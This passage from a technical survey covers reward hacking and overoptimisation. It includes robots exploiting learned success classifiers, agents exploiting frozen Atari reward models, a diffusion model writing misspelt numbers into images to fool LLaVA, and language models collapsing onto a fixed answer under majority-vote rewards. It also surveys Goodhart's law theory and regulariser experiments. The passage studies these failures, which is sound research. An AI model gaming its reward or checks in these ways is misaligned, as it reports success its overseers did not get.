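VICE assigns its new labels by rule, without anyone looking at the states. Singh and colleagues added labels from a user. At regular intervals, their system picks the state with the highest estimated probability of success from those visited since the last question, shows the user the image and asks whether the task is complete. It then adds the answer to the training data. They had first tried asking about the states on which the classifier was least certain, a standard choice, but this worked poorly. A classifier can be uncertain about many states without harming the robot's training, but the policy moves towards states that the classifier confidently mistakes for successes.

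They tested the methods on a real robot arm that received only camera images. Each task had 80 success examples, and the user answered 25 questions for pushing, 50 for draping and 75 for the bookshelf. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
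| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The zeros in the first column may not all be due to reward hacking. In a simulated door-opening task, Singh and colleagues also trained agents with a reward given only for actual success, and those agents failed about as often as the ones with a fixed classifier. A robot can fail because its reward gives too little guidance, even when the reward is correct. The gain from adding questions to VICE is easier to interpret because the algorithm was otherwise the same. This gain was large on two of the three tasks.

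The same system included a supervised regulariser called mixup, a form of data augmentation. It blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, so the classifier's output changes gradually between failure and success. In simulation, mixup helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt pushing. Singh and colleagues used it to make the reward easier to learn from, and credited the user's answers and the use of visited states as negative examples with reducing exploitation.

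### When real successes count as failures

VICE labels every visited state as a failure, including the successful ones. This hardly matters early in training. In the example above, once all 100 visited states show real success, the classifier is trained on 100 successes and 100 failures that look alike, and its estimate drops from 98% to 50%. Success still earns more than anything else, but only as long as the two sets look alike. If the designer took the example pictures in the morning and the robot works in the afternoon, the classifier can separate them by the light and give the robot's successes a probability near zero.

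Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage in a closely related method, where the classifier learns to tell an expert's episodes from the agent's and the agent earns reward for episodes that pass as the expert's. The tasks were written instructions in a gridworld, such as "go to the yellow key". As a diagnostic, the researchers used the true reward to remove the agent's successful episodes from the classifier's negative examples, but never gave that reward to the agent.

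With the smallest set of demonstrations, this raised the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5% for going to an object, from 60.4% to 98.2% for picking one up by its location, and from 26.9% to 66.7% for placing one object next to another.

They also proposed a method that does not need the true reward, since a designer who had that reward would not need the classifier. They paired each of the agent's episodes with a wrong instruction. An episode in which the agent walked to the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the red ball", so it can safely be used as a negative example. Combined with a second classifier that detects whether an episode is finished, this method brought all three tasks above 96% with the smallest set of demonstrations.

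A variant that trained the classifier only on the expert's episodes, paired with right and wrong instructions, had the opposite problem. On the hardest task, with the full set of demonstrations, the agent succeeded 53.1% of the time, against 94.9% with the unmodified method. Żołna and colleagues think the agent was exploiting the classifier. Adding the detector for finished episodes raised the success rate to 99.6%.

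When no real differences between expert and agent remain, a classifier can lower its training loss only by fitting accidental ones. This is ordinary overfitting, so a supervised regulariser could plausibly help. Żołna and colleagues suggest early stopping on a validation set for the variant trained on the expert's episodes, but leave it for future work. In the robot experiments, the user's answers directly help with false negatives, because states the user confirms as successes become positive examples.

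### Frozen reward models in Atari games

A reward model can also learn from comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. An annotator chose the better clip in each pair, with each clip lasting about 1.7 seconds. A network learned to predict rewards that explained those choices, and the agent trained on the predictions. In most runs the annotator was a program that compared clips by their true score, which let the researchers run many experiments and check the results. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, and most of the comparisons came from the agent's recent play.

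To test the finished reward models, the researchers took the one from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still being updated. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

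The reward model was already heavily regularised. Its training included

- a penalty on the weights that grew whenever the validation loss rose too far above the training loss,
- dropout and batch normalisation,
- random noise added to the input images,
- a penalty on large predicted rewards, and
- an assumption that 10% of the annotator's choices were random.

The agent's network also had a weight penalty. The new agents exploited the frozen models even with all these regularisers in place. The experiment has no run without the regularisers, so they may have prevented something worse.

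The number of labels doesn't explain the difference either, because the frozen model had learned from the full schedule of comparisons. Those comparisons covered the first agent's play, and the new agent reached situations they didn't include. While the model is still learning, an exploit that becomes common soon appears in the clips, the annotator marks it down and its predicted reward falls. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score when the model kept learning, but persistent reward hacking only with frozen models.

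Fresh labels help only to the extent that the annotator's preferences match the intended goal. In Pong and Breakout, the human annotators favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. These are specification errors, because more comparisons from the same people would have taught the same preferences.

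### Writing the answer into the picture

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) replaced the human judge with a model. Their agent was an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps, each treated as an action. LLaVA, a vision-language model, then described the image, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the original prompt.

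This worked for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original generator had never successfully drawn that scene, and training on 45 animals and three activities made the images match their prompts much more closely. But when prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the image. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA treated the text as evidence of the number, so the generator received the reward for drawing six turtles by drawing misshapen letters. This resembles the trick of the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera, except that the judge here was a model rather than a person.

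Black and colleagues trained the generator with weight decay and tight limits on the size of each update, but without a reference penalty. They write that no general method prevents overoptimisation. For the pictures they present, they looked through each model's saved versions and chose the last one before the images began to deteriorate.

That is early stopping, but a person decided when to stop by looking at the pictures, without using a validation set scored by LLaVA. In a separate test, Black and colleagues trained on one reward model and tracked the score from a second. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the second score began to fall within 25,000 queries to the first model. An independent measure can also indicate when to stop, provided it does not share the errors of the reward model used for training.

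### A language model as its own judge

Some researchers train models without an outside judge. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training a language model to answer with higher confidence (lower entropy), without telling it which answers are correct. The model's reasoning improved. A related method samples several answers to each problem, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the attempts that agree with it.

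The early gains come from the model giving its most common answer more often. Suppose a model faces ten problems. On seven, its most common answer is correct, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other three, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the correct one 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70% without it learning any new mathematics, but it then gets the other three problems wrong every time.

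*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1, which leads to reward hacking if that answer is wrong. The paper uses this to explain why performance collapsed in its experiment as training on majority votes continued.

Sharpening alone would leave the model in the example at 70%. To fall below that, the model must also change its most common answer. Suppose the correct answer to one problem is 15, and eight attempts give 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The majority answer is 12, so five attempts earn 1 point each, the other three earn nothing, and the average reward is 0.625. If all eight attempts answer 0, the majority answer is 0 and the average reward is 1. The same holds for every other problem, so a model that always answers 0 earns full reward whatever the question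 is.

The reward then cannot correct the policy, because GRPO reinforces only attempts that score above their group's average. When all eight attempts earn 1, none is above average, and the reward no longer changes the policy. A reference penalty would still apply, but it could pull the model back only if it were weighted heavily enough.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites several 2025 studies in which confidence or majority voting successfully replaced verified answers. It also cites a study by Shafayat and colleagues in which prolonged training on such proxies ended in reward hacking and collapse.

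The model's starting point partly explains these mixed results. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models, which had seen much relevant material in pretraining, improved on mathematics and science even with self-supervised rewards, while Llama models, which lacked that preparation, did not. This fits the ten-problem example, where the gain depends on how often the most common answer is already correct.

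Scoring a model's stated confidence against correct answers prevents the fixed-answer exploit but still allows others. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines rewards for stating a confidence that matches the model's accuracy. Under one of them, a small Qwen model learned to withhold educated guesses. The paper illustrates this with three hand-picked questions from the last training step.

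### Whether an entropy bonus helps

An entropy bonus seems a natural defence against a model that always gives the same answer. For a reward based on confidence, though, it works directly against the reward. If the reward is −H, where H is the entropy of the model's output, and the designer adds a bonus of αH, the total is

−H + αH = −(1 − α)H.

No value of α makes the objective favour the correct answer. With α = 0.1, training optimises the original objective multiplied by 0.9. With α = 1, the two terms cancel and training has nothing to optimise. Above 1, the best policy is to answer at random.

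With majority voting, the two terms do not cancel exactly, but a model can easily collect the bonus while keeping the exploit. Designers usually apply the bonus to every word the model produces, while the vote counts only the final answer, so the model can vary its reasoning freely and still give 0 as its final answer.

Applying the bonus to the final answer alone would force some variety. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the majority answer is 0. The best policy makes 0 more likely than each alternative by a factor of e^(1/α). The model answers 0 about 94% of the time with α = 0.2 and about 45% of the time with α = 0.5, with the remainder spread evenly over the other nine answers. The bonus might slow the collapse and give the designer longer to notice it, but it does not depend on which answer is correct.

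These conclusions follow from the definitions, not from an experiment with the bonus, but Rahman and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Their Llama models kept more varied outputs than the Qwen models throughout training and still generalised worse, so a lack of variety does not explain the Llama models' weaker results. Training a small Llama model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning, together with further pretraining on mathematics, enabled it to improve with self-supervised rewards, and both steps gave the model new data.

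## Theory on whether protection against overfitting carries over to a faulty reward

Fresh labels fixed several of the learned rewards described above, but heavy regularisation did not stop new agents from exploiting the frozen Atari reward models. There are theoretical reasons to expect this, and they also suggest where a regulariser could still help.

### What a supervised regulariser is for

Supervised regularisers are meant to lower a network's error on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that they are necessary only because data and computing power are limited. They divide a trained model's shortfall into three parts: the network may be unable to express the best solution, the sample may be misleading, or training may stop before it finds the best weights. With unlimited data and computing power,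 all three would vanish, along with the need for regularisation, but any difference between the objective and what the designer wants would remain.

Two of these errors can produce the same behaviour, as in a teaching example from *Q-Learning Lab* (2026). An agent in a small simulated world can end an episode by entering a pit, which is the best destination only if its reward exceeds about 7.8. With a reward of 5, a poorly trained agent still headed for the pit because it was a convenient shortcut. With a reward of 20, the agent headed for the pit in all ten runs, which was the best policy under the reward as written. Better training would steer the first agent away from the pit, but the second would still head for it. *Q-Learning Lab* acknowledges that the poorly trained agent was at first mistaken for a case of reward hacking.

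### A small average error and a worthless policy

Suppose a program can produce 1,000 different outputs, which fall into three groups.

| Outputs | Number | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Misjudged | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The proxy is correct on 990 of the 1,000 outputs and off by 10 on the other 10, so its mean error is 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1. Choosing an output at random earns an average true reward of 90 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.45. The policy with the highest proxy reward always produces a misjudged output, and its true reward is zero.

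A designer who checked 100 randomly drawn outputs would find no misjudged outputs about 37% of the time. A much larger check would estimate the mean error of 0.1 more precisely, but knowing the mean helps little in predicting what the best policy will do. Training error and test error may also be equal, so by the usual measure the proxy has not overfitted.

One difference from supervised learning is that the agent chooses the distribution. Let D(y) be the probability of output y when the designer measured the error, and π(y) its probability under the trained policy. If C is the largest value of π(y)/D(y), then

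average error under π ≤ C × average error under D.

A policy that chooses evenly among the ten misjudged outputs makes each of them 100 times as likely as random choice does. The mean error can therefore grow from 0.1 to 10, and in this example it does. In ordinary supervised testing C stays at 1, because an image classifier's answers don't affect which photographs it is given next.

The other difference is that the proxy's mistakes may be specification error, which more data of the same kind would not reduce. *Correlated Proxies* makes a similar point when it compares reward hacking with offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. The offline agent struggles because its record covers too little, while an agent that hacks its reward has been given the wrong reward.

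Moderate optimisation works well in this example. Suppose the designer keeps only the outputs with the highest proxy rewards and picks one at random.

| Share of outputs kept | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Top 10% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Top 5% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Top 2% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Top 1% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Keeping the top 10% earns ten times as much true reward as random choice. So a technique that only limits optimisation, such as early stopping or a reference penalty, could help a lot without correcting the proxy. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy reward rises all the way down the table. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall in true reward, but such a guarantee needs some assumption about how wrong the proxy can be.

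### The case for treating them as one problem

Goodhart's law, named after an economist, is best known in the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat overfitting as an instance of it. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. In supervised learning, G is accuracy on the whole distribution and M is accuracy on the training sample. Training selects weights with a high M, and some of those weights owe their score to a lucky ξ. In reinforcement learning, G is the true return and M is the proxy return.

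The strongest reason to take the analogy seriously is that supervised regularisers work without anyone knowing where the errors are. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten noisy points, but it often swings wildly between them. A penalty on the coefficients reduces these swings without any information about the correct values between the points. Reward designers can't list every exploit in advance, so a general penalty on extreme solutions that stopped unforeseen exploits would be more useful than any number of individual repairs.

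Overfitting and overoptimisation also develop in a similar way. An overfitted model keeps improving on its training distribution, and the proxy reward keeps rising during overoptimisation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls overoptimisation "different from overfitting" because of the first pattern, but the second makes this a weak distinction. A more useful distinction is that fresh data of the same kind exposes overfitting, whereas newly collected proxy rewards may be high while the agent is exploiting the proxy.

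Maier and colleagues give another argument for the analogy. A finite sample specifies the objective on only some of the possible inputs, so sampling error can count as a form of misspecification. They recommend limiting optimisation by stopping early or restricting the network's capacity, both familiar defences against overfitting. But they argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful.

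### Why the average error is a poor guide

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, the result of heavy optimisation depends mainly on the tails of the goal's and the discrepancy's distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can turn negative, so that a higher score indicates a worse result. A huge score then most likely comes from an ordinary option with an enormous error.

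They also analyse an intermediate case, with the goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed discrepancy. When the mean discrepancy is 0.1, the average goal among options that score above 1 is about 0.90, and stricter selection does not change this average. The 1,000-output proxy has the same mean error and a wider range of true rewards, yet fully optimising it brings the true reward to zero.

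A high correlation between measure and goal does not guarantee that strict selection is safe either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when the discrepancy between the two is thick-tailed, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the options than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before selection. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least roughly the top half. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only a rough guide. In the 1,000-output example, the correlation is about 0.82, which gives a minimum of 71% of the outputs, but keeping the top 10% works best.

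Most of these results assume that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. If so, and the error is thick-tailed, selecting harder on the proxy eventually brings the goal back down towards its ordinary average. In the 1,000-output example, the result is worse than random choice because the errors all fall on worthless outputs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They find that dependence does not change the kind of outcome when the goal and the error both have thin tails, and they construct a case with a thick-tailed error in which overoptimisation occurs.

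The analogy with overfitting is therefore weaker when it comes to tuning. Designers tune supervised regularisers by the average error on random held-out examples, which include very little of the tail of the distribution.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Skalse and colleagues cite a 2018 list by Manheim and Garrabrant of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, called regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

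In the regressional mechanism, the proxy reward overstates the best outputs because of ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An output that scores 4 points above the mean then has an expected true reward only 2 points above it. The highest-scoring output still has the highest expected true reward. Halving every score's distance from the mean would make the estimates more accurate without changing the ranking. Regularisation can improve the choice if some scores are noisier than others. If one output has three ratings and another has three hundred, pulling the first output's score towards the mean may rightly put the second ahead.

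In the causal mechanism, the proxy and the true reward usually rise together, but the agent can raise the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward unchanged. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates such a reward model. A hidden variable, user engagement, makes responses both better and longer. People's preferences depend only on quality, but the reward model's inputs are a noisy measure of quality and the response's length. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, so making a response ten units longer adds about 5.3 points of reward without improving it.

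Because the quality measure is noisy, length helps to predict quality, and using it lowers the error on new responses of the same kind. The weight on length is therefore not a symptom of overfitting. A designer who tuned weight decay on held-out responses would have no reason to remove it, and it would remain even with unlimited data. The paper's remedy is to remove the part of both the quality measure and the preferences that length predicts, which reduces the weight to about zero, but the designer has to know that length is the feature to remove.

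The extremal mechanism concerns cases where the proxy is unusually high, which may be unlike the cases the designer checked. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues are an example, since the classifier was most confident about images far from any photograph. Much overfitting has this form too, including the fitted curve that swings between its data points. Regularisation is a natural remedy because it gives up some proxy reward to keep the agent to familiar behaviour. However, a penalty on the size of the weights does this only if unfamiliar behaviour happens to need large weights.

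In the adversarial mechanism, someone with a different goal learns which proxy is in use and exploits it. A shop might train a recommendation program on star ratings, and sellers might respond by buying five-star reviews. The shop could discount products with few reviews, which is a kind of regularisation, but the sellers could then buy more reviews.

So regularisation directly addresses one of the four mechanisms, and partly addresses regressional noise that varies from case to case. Real exploits can combine several mechanisms. The cleaning robot's use of the shutter is causal because it raises the camera score without cleaning anything, and extremal because it puts the robot in a situation the designer never checked.

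### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied these effects by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, instead of people, to label the training data for a proxy reward model. In response to leogao's forum post introducing the work, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a reader suggested that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law and that regularisation might therefore be the general solution. Designers might even simplify the reward model past the point where it best fits its training data.

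A reply in the same discussion agreed that regularisation probably helps a lot, but pointed out that a learned reward is a proxy on three levels:

- The reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike those it trained on.
- It does not capture its training data perfectly.
- The data do not perfectly reflect what people want, because judges sometimes approve of things that only look good.

Any of these gaps could explain the ten misjudged outputs, and the effect of a regulariser would depend on which one did. If the training data contained nothing like them, a smoother reward model might give them less extreme scores. If the data contained correct labels for them, but the model was too simple to represent ten exceptions among 1,000 outputs, stronger regularisation would make the error worse. If the judges themselves gave the ten outputs top marks, a closer fit to the judgements would preserve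 the error. Regularisation might then reduce it by accident if the ten outputs had little in common.

The reply's main objection was that regularisation fails if the simplest generalisation of the training data is a bad one. Suppose people rate summaries of long reports without having time to read the reports. A reward model could learn to recognise summaries that are accurate, or summaries that look accurate to a hurried reader. The two rules agree on most of the training data. Where they disagree, the ratings support the second rule, because the ratings record what the raters believed. The second rule may also be simpler, since it requires no comparison with the report. A regulariser that favours simple rules would then push the reward model towards the second rule.

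Neural networks already have some bias towards simple solutions. Maier and colleagues describe how this bias leads networks to rely on shortcuts, such as recognising insects by the leaves behind them. The same bias often helps a network generalise. It helps to the extent that the simple pattern in the data is also the one the designer cares about.

The gold-standard experiments can't fully test this objection, because the synthetic judge's preferences are the true reward by definition. leogao acknowledges that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and human intent, and that this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty. leogao also predicts that repeated rounds of labelling and training will reduce extremal failures but not regressional ones. This prediction fits the experiments with VICE and the Atari games, in which fresh labels covered the agent's latest behaviour.

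### Proxies that no agent could exploit

Limits on optimisation would be unnecessary if designers could find a proxy that stayed safe however hard an agent optimised it. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues, that such unhackable proxies hardly ever exist, rests on a simple fact about returns. For a policy that visits state s and takes action a a total of F(s, a) times, with later visits discounted, the return is

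J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a).

For a given reward R, the expected return is a linear function of the visit counts, like the height of a tilted plane. A proxy and a true reward give two planes. If the planes tilt in different directions, some small step goes up on one and down on the other. The theorem's two exceptions are when the planes tilt the same way and when one of them is flat.

The argument needs a set of policies that allows a small step in any direction, which randomised policies provide. In the three-room example, the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone. But suppose the robot can also clean the attic with a probability of one half and leave the other rooms alone. This policy earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two policies now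 rank in opposite orders under the two rewards.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the agent may use only policies whose return is close to the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room for small steps in every direction. By the same reasoning, it holds for all policies within a small KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every action some probability. A limit on divergence may restrict how much harm an agent can do, but it does not make the proxy unhackable. A small neural network may be unable to take a step in every direction, in which case the theorem does not apply.

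Skalse and colleagues proved that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this statement, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. With just two policies, for example, a second reward either ranks them the same way as the first, reverses the ranking or ranks them equally, and none of these gives a non-trivial unhackable proxy. The correction has little practical effect. A larger obstacle for designers is that the proof constructs the proxy by gradually altering the true reward until some policies tie, and designers use proxies because they lack the true reward.

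The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It does not cover a task whose reward depends on the whole history of an episode, unless the state includes a record of that history.

The main objection is that the definition is too strict, which *Correlated Proxies* says is "clearly" the case and Skalse and colleagues themselves say is arguably so. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank a single pair of policies in opposite order, even if the difference in true reward is tiny or training would never find either policy. The definition is also symmetric. An agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change, which would earn a high true reward and a low proxy reward. This makes the dishwashing reward hackable, though nobody would worry about it. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring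 reversals below some size, or weighting them by the chance that training encounters them.

Another way to relax the standard is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy under a repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The proxy may still put other pairs of policies in the wrong order. This weaker guarantee is more useful in practice because a designer who only wants to avoid making a trusted policy worse can accept those errors.

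### Which exploits a regulariser should stop

The 1,000-output example says nothing about how training gets from a random policy to a misjudged output. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that makes outputs more likely if they score above the policy's current average. In the simplest version of their model, each output has an adjustable score that determines its probability, and training changes the score at the rate

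π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where r(y) is the output's proxy reward and V is the average proxy reward under the current policy.

If all 1,000 outputs start out equally likely, V is 0.55. The score of each misjudged output then grows at a rate proportional to 9.45, against 4.45 for each good output, so training favours the exploit from the start. If the starting policy almost never produces a misjudged output, the good outputs become dominant first, and V rises to about 5. The reward for a misjudged output is still 5 points above average, but the growth of its score is also proportional to its probability, so the score of an output with a probability of one in a million starts growing a thousand times more slowly than that of an output with a probability of one in a thousand.

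Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs, which they call benign, have almost no effect on training up to a given time. Other errors are beneficial, because giving a mediocre output too low a reward can keep the policy from settling on it. But the guarantee for improbable outputs weakens quickly as training goes on. In their bound, the permitted starting probability shrinks in proportion to e^(−10B²T), where T is the training time and B is the size of the largest set of features describing an output. With B = 1, each additional unit of time divides the permitted probability by about 22,000. This is a worst-case bound for a simplified policy with a single prompt, so errors on much more probable outputs may also be harmless in real training.

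Their equations also indicate why a broad error is more dangerous than a narrow one. Outputs that share features affect each other's scores, so reinforcing one overlong answer makes others more likely. An exploit that works for any long answer can therefore spread quickly even if each particular answer is rare, whereas one that works only for a single odd string of characters doesn't become more likely when other outputs are reinforced.

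Weight decay adds a preference for strategies that need only small weights. In the cleaning example, sweeping earns 60 camera points and lowering the shutter earns 100. Suppose a network needs a total squared weight of 25 to sweep but only 4 to lower the shutter. After the charge of ½λ‖θ‖², the scores are

- sweeping: 60 − 12.5λ
- shutter: 100 − 2λ.

No positive λ makes sweeping the better choice, and raising λ widens the gap. If the shutter is replaced with an intricate exploit that also earns 100 but needs a total squared weight of 100, the exploit scores 100 − 50λ, which falls below the score for sweeping once λ exceeds about 1.07. Sweeping remains better than doing nothing until λ reaches 4.8, so weight decay produces the intended behaviour over a wide range of λ, from about 1.07 to 4.8.

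Random disturbances to the agent's actions should have a similar effect. If an exploit needs 20 exact actions in a row and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, it succeeds about 36% of the time. Its expected reward drops from 100 to about 36, well below the reward for sweeping if occasional slips barely reduce that reward. Disturbances should give little protection against lowering a shutter, which takes one action that the robot can try again if it fails. A related argument about flat and sharp optima concerns disturbances to the weights instead of the actions.

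These arguments lead to a testable prediction. A supervised regulariser should reduce reward hacking if the proxy's error is narrow and hard to reach, so that exploiting it takes precise behaviour or a long search. It should do little if the degenerate strategy is simple and works in many conditions, and it may even encourage such a strategy. The boat's loop and the overturned brick look like simple strategies, so weight decay or dropout would probably not have prevented them.

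A fair test has to measure how narrow and how reachable an exploit is before training with the regulariser begins. Otherwise a researcher could call an exploit narrow just because the regulariser stopped it. The researcher could measure reachability by how often the starting policy finds the exploit, and breadth by how much of the proxy reward remains after small changes to the agent's actions. The researcher also needs to check that the true reward rises, since a regulariser that merely weakens training can lower the proxy reward without improving the behaviour. A longer or better search finds exploits that a short run would miss, so a regulariser that works in a small experiment may work less well on a more capable agent.

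## Experiments on regularising the agent's own network

In theory, weight decay and similar techniques should block narrow exploits and leave simple, broad ones in place. Few experiments test this directly, but several come close.

### A misleading cue in supervised learning

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with artificial backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed one on land. A network could therefore do well on average by using the background. They ran similar tests on celebrity photographs (CelebA), where hair colour correlated with gender, and on pairs of sentences (MultiNLI), where words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction.

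They compared two objectives. The usual one minimises the average error over all training examples. The other minimises the error of whichever group of examples, such as waterbirds on land, has the highest error. The table gives the accuracy on new examples from the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Objective | Standard settings | Strong weight decay | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
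| Birds | Average | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Birds | Worst group | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Average | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 65.7% | – | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

With the usual objective, stronger regularisation made the bird classifier rely more on the background. Under standard settings, the network memorised every training photograph, including the 56 exceptions. Weight decay 10,000 times stronger than the default prevented this, so the network stopped fitting the examples that affected the average least, and its training accuracy on the worst group fell from 100% to 35.7%. Its average accuracy on new photographs fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%, so a designer watching the average would hardly have noticed the problem.

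With the worst-group objective, the same regularisers helped a great deal on both image datasets. The network still couldn't memorise every training example, but errors on the exceptions now raised the training loss the most. On the sentence pairs, early stopping helped in the same way, while stronger weight decay gave similar or worse results.

The worst-group objective requires a background label for every training photograph, so the designer must already know that the background is a misleading cue. For an agent with a faulty reward, the designer would have to know the exploit in advance.

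### Higher scores on the training reward

Liu and colleagues tested six regularisers on simulated robots, applying each to the policy network alone. The six were weight decay, dropout, the entropy bonus, L1 regularisation (a penalty on the absolute size of the weights), weight clipping (a hard limit on each weight) and batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network using the statistics of the current batch of data). They used four training algorithms, A2C, TRPO, PPO and SAC, on nine control tasks, which gives 36 cases. They tested dropout in only 27 of these because it doesn't work with TRPO.

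A regulariser counted as improving a case if its average return over five runs, minus one standard deviation, was higher than both the unregularised average and a minimum score. It counted as hurting a case if its average plus one standard deviation was below the unregularised average.

| Regulariser | Improved | Hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| Entropy bonus | 44.4% | 0.0% |
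| L1 regularisation | 44.4% | 2.8% |
| Dropout | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Weight clipping | 30.6% | 5.6% |
| Batch normalisation | 13.9% | 66.7% |

Weight decay helped more often on the six harder tasks (66.7% of cases) than on the three easier ones (25%). It never hurt performance, partly because the researchers chose a suitable strength before comparing weight decay with the baseline.

Liu and colleagues measured success by the same reward they trained on, so they did not test whether regularisation protects against a faulty reward. By their measure, weight decay would have counted as an improvement if it had helped the CoastRunners boat circle its lagoon more efficiently. They did show that weight decay can make an agent better at earning whatever reward it is given, which is a reason for caution when that reward has a loophole.

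### New levels of the same game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on levels they had never played. In their game, CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and earns a fixed reward for reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on any number of them. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and some overfitting remained even with 16,000.

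With 500 training levels, weight decay and dropout both narrowed the gap in scores between training levels and new ones, though dropout narrowed it less. Batch normalisation and data augmentation, which covered parts of the screen with coloured rectangles, also raised scores on new levels. Adding randomness helped more than any of these methods. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones gave a similar gain to increasing the entropy bonus.

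Combining weight decay, augmentation and batch normalisation gave slightly better results than using any one alone. That ranking may not hold in other experiments, since batch normalisation did worst of the methods added to weight decay and augmentation in a later CoinRun study, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019).

CoinRun tests whether regularisation protects against sampling error, not against a faulty reward, because the new levels use the same reward as the training levels. Testing on new levels would not detect an agent that had learned to run right and ignore the coin, because the coin is always at the far right and the agent would still collect it.

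### Smaller networks

An agent with a small network may be unable to carry out an elaborate exploit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's capability affects reward hacking. They used nine hand-written proxy rewards in four simulators: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of weights in the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, trained each agent on a proxy and scored it on the true reward.

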